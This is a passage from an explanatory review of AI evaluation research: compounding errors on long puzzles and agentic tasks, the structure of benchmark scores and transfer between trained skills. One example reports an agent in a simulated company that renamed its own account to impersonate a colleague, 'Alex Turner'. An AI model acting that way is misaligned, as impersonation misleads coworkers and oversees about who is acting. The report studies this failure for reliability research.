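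Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of space left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

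*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment drafted largely by Claude Opus, raised two main objections. The first was that the Tower of Hanoi requires extremely long answers. At about ten tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows only 12 or 13 disks. Models sometimes stopped early, giving length as the reason. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small.

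The second objection was that the models had received zero marks on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is plainly right, but the one about length explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. Lawsen acknowledged that most models collapsed well before they ran out of space. Shojaee and colleagues added that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and the model still struggled at about eight disks.

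Compounding errors would produce much of the collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the success rate. A model that solves six disks 90% of the time would solve seven 81% of the time, and its success rate would fall to 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% for eight to eleven disks, even if its accuracy on each move stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of puzzles with eight disks, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. Squaring 18% gives a predicted success rate of about 3% at nine disks, where Shojaee and colleagues report a collapse. With a true success rate of 3%, a model would fail all 25 attempts almost half the time.

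The early errors are also consistent with constant accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, half of all attempts contain an error by move 69, however long the puzzle is. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten, so its accuracy on early moves apparently varied with the size of the puzzle.

Sinha and colleagues take the results to mean that the models could plan but failed to execute. The models began with many correct moves and could write a program for the whole solution. Being told the method did not help them, presumably because they could already produce it. This interpretation is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, although the models may have memorized the program, since the puzzle is so famous.

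It is less convincing for River Crossing, which has no simple rule to repeat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved puzzles of that size, as well as one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when the model has to find the steps itself.

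### One hard step among many easy ones

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) studied execution in more detail, again with the strategy supplied and without tools. Its simplest remedy for failures on long tasks was to split the tasks into single moves. The model sees only the current position, makes one move, and then starts afresh with the new position, so it cannot condition on its earlier mistakes. This generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once.

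A model given only the current position cannot detect its earlier mistakes. Asking for each move several times and taking a majority vote can reduce errors. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step, up to 12 disks. If errors are independent, a majority of three votes cuts an 8% error rate to 1.8%. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but at a few the model was wrong more than half the time. At those steps, voting increases errors, raising a 60% error rate to 65%.

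The hard steps usually involved copying. When a checker joined a long row of the same colour, o4-mini often left out one of the checkers in the row. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so their difficulty did not come only from the puzzle itself.

LEAD, the method that gives the paper its name, first asks for the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. Otherwise, the model writes out eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the method keeps only continuations that match the moves already made. It then takes a vote among them. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, using little reasoning, solved Checkers Jumping with each method:

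| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move at a time | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers but never solved the one with 15, which should be easier. A single hard step is enough to cause this inconsistency.

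LEAD works partly because a model can find a move easier when it starts a few moves earlier. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move with 15 checkers right about half the time when it started at that position, but every time when it started two or three moves earlier. A test of isolated steps can therefore underestimate a model's ability as well as overestimate it. However, LEAD used 17 times as many tokens as making one move at a time when there were 16 checkers, and 74 times as many when there were 17.

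Average accuracy is also misleading when accuracy varies from step to step. Suppose a model always gets 194 of 195 moves right and always gets the other one wrong. Its average accuracy is 99.5%, so the formula gives it a 37% chance of solving the puzzle, but its true chance is zero. An evaluator who tested 20 randomly chosen moves would miss the one it gets wrong about 90% of the time.

### What counts as a step in agentic work?

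The number of moves in a puzzle is fixed, but an agent can often combine many operations into one script, so the t in the formula depends on how the agent works. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) separate the amount of work in a task from its depth. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in order because the agent has to read one result before it can choose the next command. They estimated depth by telling agents how many turns they had and finding the smallest limit at which one of two models succeeded.

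Of 296 computer-generated terminal tasks that a model had solved, 94% needed three turns or fewer. Tasks in one dataset took a reported average of 16.3 turns, but most took a single turn when the model was told to hurry. Among human-written tasks with the same amount of work, greater depth was correlated with lower success rates (r = −0.31). After accounting for depth, the number of turns an agent took did not further help predict difficulty.

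Huang and colleagues then built 105 deeper tasks, most of them with six segments that the agent receives one after another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and completed all six in 47% of runs. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74% and completed all six in 16%. These results don't test the compounding formula, although 0.88⁶ is 46% and 0.74⁶ is 16%. Each average is a geometric mean of the segment pass rates, counting only the runs that reached each segment, so raising it to the sixth power has to give the share of runs that finished. A real test would measure each segment separately, from a correct starting point, and then predict the result for the whole task.

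### Independent steps, equal steps and no repair

None of the formula's three assumptions holds well in agentic work. Steps are not independent, because an early error can affect every later step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Those turns all followed from the same mistake, so it would make no sense to count them as 81 independent chances to fail.

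In 95 failed runs by teams of agents, the original error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the end, but the agents usually ignored it, and no response removed the error. An AI model annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents repair their mistakes and succeed.

Steps also differ in difficulty, both within a task and between tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided counting steps by measuring tasks by how long a person would need. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of that time fitted METR's early results well. Under that model, the 50% time horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, because ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) = 3.1. Kwa and colleagues had found a ratio of 4 to 6, so success falls more gradually as tasks get longer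 than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls during a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the gradual decline does not prove that agents become more reliable as they work. A mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent's accuracy on each step is 99.9% for half of all tasks and 98% for the other half. The overall success rate is 52% at 100 steps. From that rate, the compounding formula would predict 27% at 200 steps, but the true figure is 42%, because most of the runs that are still correct after 100 steps are on the easy tasks.

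The assumption that agents never repair errors is the least realistic for current models. Kwa and colleagues saw newer models adapt to mistakes where an older one had repeated failed actions. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks perfectly when it could take 100 steps and 76.5% when it could take 200. The extra steps let the agent finish work and correct errors, since a higher limit could not help this much if each added step were only another chance to fail.

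Some models use their steps better than others. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), 28% of GPT-6 Astra's commands in the first 40 steps of long runs repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent may repeat a command for a good reason, such as rerunning a test after a fix, or because it is stuck.

Evaluators can easily check the formula by testing chains of different lengths. If a model completes 20 steps 80% of the time, the formula predicts 64% for 40 steps and 41% for 80. If the model does worse than predicted, its errors may be causing more errors, or the longer chains may contain a hard step. If it does better, it may be repairing its mistakes, or some chains may be much easier than others. Evaluators can also measure recovery directly by putting a mistake into a half-finished task and seeing whether the model finds and fixes it.

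## Do scores on different tasks reflect one ability or several?

Adding numbers and repairing software share few steps, so an evaluator cannot predict performance on one from the other by multiplying success rates. The scores may still be related if both tasks depend on the same ability. To find out, researchers collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks and estimate the dimensionality of the scores, which is the number of separate abilities needed to account for the differences between models. If one ability is enough, a benchmark that is cheap to run can stand in for an expensive one. Otherwise, the cheap benchmark is useful only if it tests the abilities that the expensive task requires.

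### Three methods on a small table

These are invented scores for five models on two coding tests and two mathematics tests, in per cent:

| | Coding A | Coding B | Maths A | Maths B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 35 | 41 | 23 | 21 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 42 | 30 | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| Model 3 | 42 | 42 | 64 | 52 | 50 |
| Model 4 | 50 | 62 | 60 | 68 | 60 |
| Model 5 | 81 | 75 | 63 | 61 | 70 |

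The models get steadily better overall, but Models 1 and 5 are stronger at coding and the other three at mathematics. Scores on the two coding tests correlate at 0.86, and scores on the two mathematics tests at 0.89. Each coding test correlates with each mathematics test at 0.60.

Principal component analysis puts the test scores on the same scale and finds the weighted sum that varies most across the models, called the first component. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Here the first component weights all four tests about equally, so it ranks the models by their average score, and it accounts for 77% of the variation. The second has positive weights for coding and negative weights for mathematics, and accounts for 17%. A component's eigenvalue is its share of the variation multiplied by the number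 of tests, which gives 3.07 for the first and 0.69 for the second.

Factor analysis assumes that each score is caused by one or more unobserved abilities, called factors, plus something specific to the test. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor, and if there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The coding tests would then need loadings of about 0.93 to produce their correlation of 0.86, and the mathematics tests would need about 0.94. This would give coding and mathematics a correlation of 0.93 × 0.94 = 0.87, far above the actual 0.60. Two factors with a correlation of 0.68 fit the table much better.

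Parallel analysis checks which components are larger than chance would produce. A program generates many random tables of the same shape and keeps a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in, say, 95% of them. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), a theoretical paper on what benchmark collections miss, gives an approximate threshold of (1 + √(k/n))² for k tests and n models. For five models and four tests, the threshold is 3.6, so even the first component could be due to chance. With 100 models and the same correlations, the threshold would be 1.44, and the first component would easily pass.

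Parallel analysis would reject the second component however many models there were, because its eigenvalue is only 0.69 and eigenvalues in random tables average 1. It would keep a single component even though the table contains two distinct abilities. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* points out that the number of significant components is only a lower bound on the number of abilities, since the tests may miss some abilities and the models may hardly differ in others.

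### Epoch AI's benchmark scores

AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Some of the individual correlations are very uncertain, because two unrelated rankings of only five models often have a correlation of 0.5 or more.

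Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis in which the first component explained about half the variance in benchmark scores. Its twelve largest weights, which made up 80% of the total, were all positive, so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well on most of the benchmarks. Those weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

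The second component was borderline in the parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights were for agentic benchmarks, such as OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer. It had negative weights for two vision benchmarks and for the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The negative weights mean that among models with the same general level, those better at agentic work tend to be worse at mathematics and vision, not that agentic skill harms mathematics.

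Epoch AI filled in many models' missing benchmark scores using the scores of similar models, which may make the table look more regular than it is. But according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), recent Claude models were still better at software engineering than their general level would suggest. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level.

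### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The high correlations are the reason Epoch AI summarises each model with a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is the two-parameter version of IRT, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, here called the slope. The index currently combines 41 benchmarks and can compare two models that have none in common, as long as other models link the benchmarks they took. It can therefore track progress for years, even though individual benchmarks soon become too easy. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

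Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) say that one number cannot capture everything a model can do. They used a single number for simplicity and then looked at where it failed. Its predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A highly specialised model can also get a low index even if it excels in its field.

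### How many factors do other studies find?

Other collections of scores also have one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis allowed up to three factors. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two factors explained more than 90% of the variance in public benchmark scores.

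A small factor can still help with prediction. Zhu (2026) showed this in *One Capability or Many?* using the scores of 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, because the second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 that random tables can reach. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. On four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement is modest, and the average did better than the three factors when the prediction method used decision trees, though those methods were less accurate overall.

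The strongest case for a single ability comes from MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed the answers of 1,000 open models using a version of IRT with separate abilities for science and non-science subjects. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, which means that either one accounts for 93% of the variation in the other. Paquin and Jain still conclude that the abilities are separable, because the correlation is clearly below 1 and the two-ability version predicts unseen answers better.

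The remaining 7% matters most when models have similar scores. Choosing the 50 best models for scientific work by overall MMLU score, rather than by science questions alone, would change about 22% of the choices. All MMLU questions also have the same format and most can be answered from memory, so the scores provide little evidence about whether answering questions and repairing software depend on the same ability.

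*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures of ability using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. It favoured a structure with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. On answers not used to fit it, this structure gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general ability alone. A structure with six unrelated abilities also reached 95%, but it fitted the relationships between answers worst. The benchmark-specific abilities may not be real skills, because they could also reflect a benchmark's answer format or near-duplicate questions.

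### Four abilities instead of one

A single scale becomes harder to defend when people are included. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. In August 2026, an extension of the Epoch index therefore gave every test-taker four abilities, and it included groups of people ranging from average adults to committees of experts. These are the benchmarks most closely tied to each ability:

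| Ability | Examples of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Science knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic work | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ |

A statistical model with four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than one with a single ability. Part of the improvement probably comes from the human groups, whose strengths differ greatly from those of the AI models.

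However, the data are too sparse to settle the number of abilities. Only 6% of the score table was filled, with about six scores per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting program produced different sets of abilities. The final version adds the assumptions that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that a new model is usually better than its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs reached a second solution that fitted the scores equally well. The best models had probably overtaken average people on abstract puzzles in the majority solution, but not in the second.

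The fourth ability may also partly reflect when the benchmarks were run. The benchmarks that define it most clearly had not been run on any model released after mid-2024, so there is no direct evidence of how newer models compare on it.

### Can one ability make up for another?

With several abilities, an evaluator also needs to know how they combine. In a compensatory model, strength in one makes up for weakness in another. In a non-compensatory model, the task requires both. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used these formulas, shown here for two abilities:

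compensatory: P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

non-compensatory: P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, d is the overall difficulty of the item, and b₁ and b₂ are its difficulties on each ability. Two invented models show the difference, with d = 1 and both b₁ and b₂ set to 0:

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced model | 1 | 1 | 73% | 53% |
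| Lopsided model | 3 | −1 | 73% | 26% |

An evaluator who measured only the first ability would expect the lopsided model to do better. The two models succeed equally often under the compensatory formula, but the lopsided model succeeds half as often as the other model under the non-compensatory one. The non-compensatory formula resembles multiplying the success rates of a task's steps, with abilities in place of steps.

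Huang and colleagues tested both formulas on 1,040 planning questions of eight types, using open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The non-compensatory formula with two abilities best balanced accuracy and simplicity, and it predicted 86.1% of unseen results correctly. The compensatory formula with two abilities predicted 84.7%, the same as a formula with one ability, so adding a second ability improved predictions only when the abilities were non-compensatory.

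The first ability covers single actions, such as working out which moves are possible and what each would change. The second covers the whole problem, such as whether a situation can ever be reached and what every successful plan must include. Using larger models and written reasoning improved the first ability but had little effect on the second. Procedural tests measure something close to applying the rules for one action at a time, so a model could improve steadily on them while its ability to judge whether a goal is reachable hardly changed. It is unclear whether the same split exists in today's leading models, which are much larger.

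### Averages can change the count

The number of dimensions also depends on whether researchers analyse individual answers or average scores. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined a benchmark of function calling, in which a model must choose and use the right software functions. The second component accounted for 26% of the variance in the average scores for each category, but only 5% in the individual answers. Sha and Zhao conclude that averaging can inflate the apparent dimensionality up to fivefold.

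Unequal category sizes are one way this can happen. A benchmark might have 980 items of one kind and 20 of another, with unrelated scores on the two kinds. In a table with one average for each kind, both columns count equally, so each component holds half the variance. In a table of all 1,000 items, the second kind makes up only 2% of the columns.

Averaging can also have the opposite effect, making scores appear to reflect fewer abilities, because it cancels out differences between individual items. Sha and Zhao measure effective dimensionality by squaring the sum of the eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance and K if K components share it equally. The invented table of coding and mathematics scores has an effective dimensionality of 1.6. For MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, they found an effective dimensionality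 of 1.1 using averages for its 14 subjects and 6.8 using individual questions.

The higher figure is not a count of real abilities either, because pass-or-fail results contain a lot of noise, which Sha and Zhao estimate roughly doubles the measure. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, had an effective dimensionality of 29, but only eight components were larger than chance would produce. When they split the models into random halves, only the first component was clearly the same in both, and the second was borderline. The six average scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard had an effective dimensionality of 1.7, so they provide much less than six separate pieces of information.

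### Release date and model size

Much of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose ten old models average 20% on two benchmarks and ten new ones average 80%. Within each group, scores vary by about 10 points, and a model's score on one benchmark doesn't predict its score on the other. The correlation across all 20 models is still about 0.9.

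Ho and colleagues found that their single capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025. Any two measures that improve with time will be highly correlated over such a long period, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the score can separate two models released in the same month.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) subtracted the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The same adjustment to Zhu's data lowered the share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no fall. One dimension therefore still dominates among models of similar age, but probably less than the raw scores suggest.

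Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been breaking up since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among the newest. The newest group had only four models, far too few to establish a decline. Four models allow at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

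Model size causes a similar problem. The models in the MMLU study ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, and larger models usually do better in every subject. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. It gave a more parsimonious fit than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an approach based on size and principal components.

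The choice of models can reverse a correlation. Among 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Among 188 better-known models, it was −0.64. They attribute the reversal mainly to the mix of model sizes, but it persisted after they adjusted for size, with correlations of 0.32 in the full group and −0.63 in the smaller one. Training methods and the selection of the 188 models probably also contributed.

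Larger and newer models are often more capable, so adjusting for size and release date can remove real differences in ability. Whether to adjust depends on the decision. A forecaster asking how much better next year's models will be can use the trend over time. A company choosing between two current models of similar size should instead look at how task scores correlate among models like those two.

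### One underlying ability or improvement everywhere at once

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each has to be improved separately. Benchmark scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on many abilities at once.

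A single ability and several separate abilities can produce the same score table. The general component in the invented table could be an ability that grows from Model 1 to Model 5. It could also be the developer's budget, if each developer spent separately on coding data and mathematics data and richer developers bought more of both. The table contains only the resulting scores, and their correlations are the same in both cases.

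Psychologists have debated this question about human intelligence for over a century. Krakauer distinguishes the general factor, as a statistical summary of test scores, from the claim that one mental capacity causes those scores. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival explanation, that different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small skills. For example, if four benchmarks each depend on a random 60 of 100 independent skills, any two benchmarks share about 36 skills, which gives a correlation of 36/60 = 0.6. The first component then accounts for 70% of the variance, close to what several of the studies above found, even though this example includes no general ability.

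Epoch AI sees the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to buy it if training in one field improved all the others. But they might buy it and still benefit from such transfer.

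Researchers could test models on an unusual task that no developer had trained them on. If scores on it still correlated with the general factor, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. A more direct test is to train a model on one kind of task and measure whether it improves on others.

The answer affects how far an evaluator can trust a simple test. If one ability determines performance on both simple and complex tasks, scores on the two should stay correlated even if developers change how they train their models. If the abilities are separate and developers happen to improve both, the correlation could disappear once a developer focuses only on simple tasks.

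### Why a general factor does not put tasks in order

Even if one ability explained all the scores, that would not show that models must master simple tasks before complex ones. Principal component analysis and factor analysis usually begin by subtracting each test's average score, which removes information about which tests are harder. In the invented table, all four tests average 50%. If every model had scored 20 points higher on both mathematics tests, mathematics would be easier than coding, but the correlations, components and factors would be the same.

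The Epoch index estimates each benchmark's difficulty, but the benchmarks have unequal slopes, so which of two benchmarks is harder can depend on the model, as it can for single items in item response theory (IRT). For example, WeirdML should be easier than ARC-AGI for a model with an index of 140 but harder for one with an index of 150.

A high correlation also does not mean that one task depends on another. Science and non-science scores on MMLU are almost perfectly correlated, but a model does not need to know history to answer physics questions.

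## Are complex skills learned from simpler ones?

A training experiment can test whether one skill depends on another more directly than a correlation can. Researchers take two copies of one model, train one copy on skill A, and test both on skill B. The copies have the same size and earlier training, so a difference on B must come from the training on A or from chance.

If complex skills depend on simpler ones, training a model on a simple skill it lacks should improve the complex one. A model should also not learn a complex skill before the simpler ones it depends on. Researchers can check this order without further training by testing versions of a model saved at different points in its training. This method can cover many skills, but it gives weaker evidence than an experiment that trains one skill, because all the skills change at once.

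### The order in which skills appear

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked models' performance on 91 small tasks during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that skills appear in a stable order that is similar across models, and that combined skills appear after the skills they combine. The 53 simple tasks include copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word and naming a country's capital. The 38 composite tasks chain simple ones together, such as turning *run* into *RUNNING*, or translating the Spanish *hola* into English and reversing the result to get *olleh*.

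The study covered ten open models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. A task counted as having "emerged" at the first saved version of a model that got more than 80% of the task's questions right. Copying emerged first in all models, followed by changing the case of letters, changing word endings, translation, and then most of the composite tasks. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which tasks emerged averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, although Amber trained mostly on ordinary text and Crystal largely on code.

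The agreement was much weaker, with an average correlation of 0.53, when a task counted as learned once a model reached half of its own best accuracy. That definition works poorly for weak models, since a model that never gets above 10% would "learn" the task at 5%. But the drop also means that models share the order in which tasks reach a useful accuracy, though not necessarily the order in which tasks start to improve.

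### Composites that came before their parts

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either of its two parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three, which Liu and colleagues call weak and strong inversions, respectively. The paper lists only 38 composites and does not explain why it counts 76 cases.

The 54 cases are weaker evidence than they look. Fourteen of the 38 composites involve reversing a word, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training. A task the model never learns cannot be learned before its parts. Composites are also likely to reach a fixed accuracy later than their parts for arithmetical reasons. If a model gets each of two independent parts right 80% of the time, it gets the combination right only 64% of the time, and the combination reaches 80% when the parts reach about 89%. The fact that composites are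 learned later therefore does not show that learning the parts helped the model learn the combination.

The exceptions reflect the design of the tests as much as the abilities of the models. All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. The example for the separate first-letter task uses a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", whereas the composites use single words, as in turning *AFGHANISTAN* into *a*. The separate task may therefore be harder than the composites. Other composites allow shortcuts. A model asked for the first letter of the English translation of *hola* can answer *h* without translating, because *hola* and *hello* begin with the same letter.

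Still, in 22 of the 76 cases, an evaluator who assumed that the model could not perform the composite until it had mastered both parts would have been wrong for some of the training run.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict a model's accuracy on a composite over the course of training without testing it on that composite. They recorded the model's average internal activity while it did each task correctly, looked for tasks with similar activity, and combined those tasks' accuracy curves. The predictions were off by about 11 percentage points on average when they used both simple tasks and other composites, and by 24 when they used simple tasks alone. The curves predicted from simple tasks alone still had roughly the right shape, with an average r² of 0.69, compared with 0.75 when other composites were included. Simple tasks gave a fair idea of when the model would improve on a composite,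 but a poor idea of how well it would do.

### From logic puzzles to olympiad mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tested how training a model on one skill affected another. They further trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on four kinds of logic puzzle. In Bridges, for example, the solver connects islands with the required number of bridges. This additional training contained no mathematics, although the model's earlier training did.

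The model first imitated correct puzzle solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers and the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones. One version used the ordinary reward, and another added a bonus for correct solutions with unusual reasoning. The table shows the results on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems:

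| Training | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of 32 (pass@32) |
|---|---|---|
| No puzzles | 1.5% | 16% |
| Imitation | 2.7% | 23% |
| Imitation, then ordinary reward | 2.8% | 29% |
| Imitation, then reward with bonus | 3.2% | 36% |

The rises from 16% to 36% and from 1.5% to 3.2% both come from the same 3,200 attempts per model. The original model got about 48 attempts right across 16 problems, an average of three per solved problem. The best puzzle-trained model got about 102 right across 36 problems, an average of slightly fewer than three. It solved more problems, but on average it was no more reliable on the ones it could solve.

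A single-attempt score doesn't show this distinction. One model might always solve the same 3 problems out of 100, while another has a 3% chance on every problem. Both score 3% on pass@1, but their pass@32 scores are 3% and about 62%. A mathematician who can check answers automatically may not mind discarding 31 wrong ones, but a user who sees only one answer from the puzzle-trained model would get a wrong one about 97% of the time.

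The success rate on single attempts (pass@1) also improved on easier problems. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, imitation raised it from 9.4% to 27%, and reinforcement learning added at most another 2.6 points.

### What did the puzzles teach?

Before the additional training, the model already solved some of the olympiad problems but none of the test puzzles, so solving the puzzles was not a prerequisite for the mathematics. The version with the ordinary reward averaged 64% on the four puzzles, compared with 57% for the version with the bonus, but it solved fewer olympiad problems.

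Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the transfer to general habits of reasoning. They used a classifier to divide the models' written reasoning into steps such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis and backtracking. The original model averaged 2.8 steps per answer on the olympiad problems. After imitation it averaged 19.6, and it had begun to propose hypotheses and abandon those that failed. The ordinary reward then produced longer runs of computing and checking but cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The bonus restored much of the lost hypothesizing and backtracking.

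This is plausible, but the stronger model's solutions taught a style of reasoning as well as puzzle solving. To separate these effects, the researchers would need another copy that imitated the same model on an unrelated subject. The advantage of the bonus is also uncertain. Of the 25 problems that only one of the two reward versions solved, the version with the bonus solved 16. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time. The study also used only one original model.

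### Transfer between generated tasks

Reasoning Gym, the library of question generators described earlier, allows many more combinations of training and test. Stojanovski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on one category of tasks and tested them on others:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
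| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
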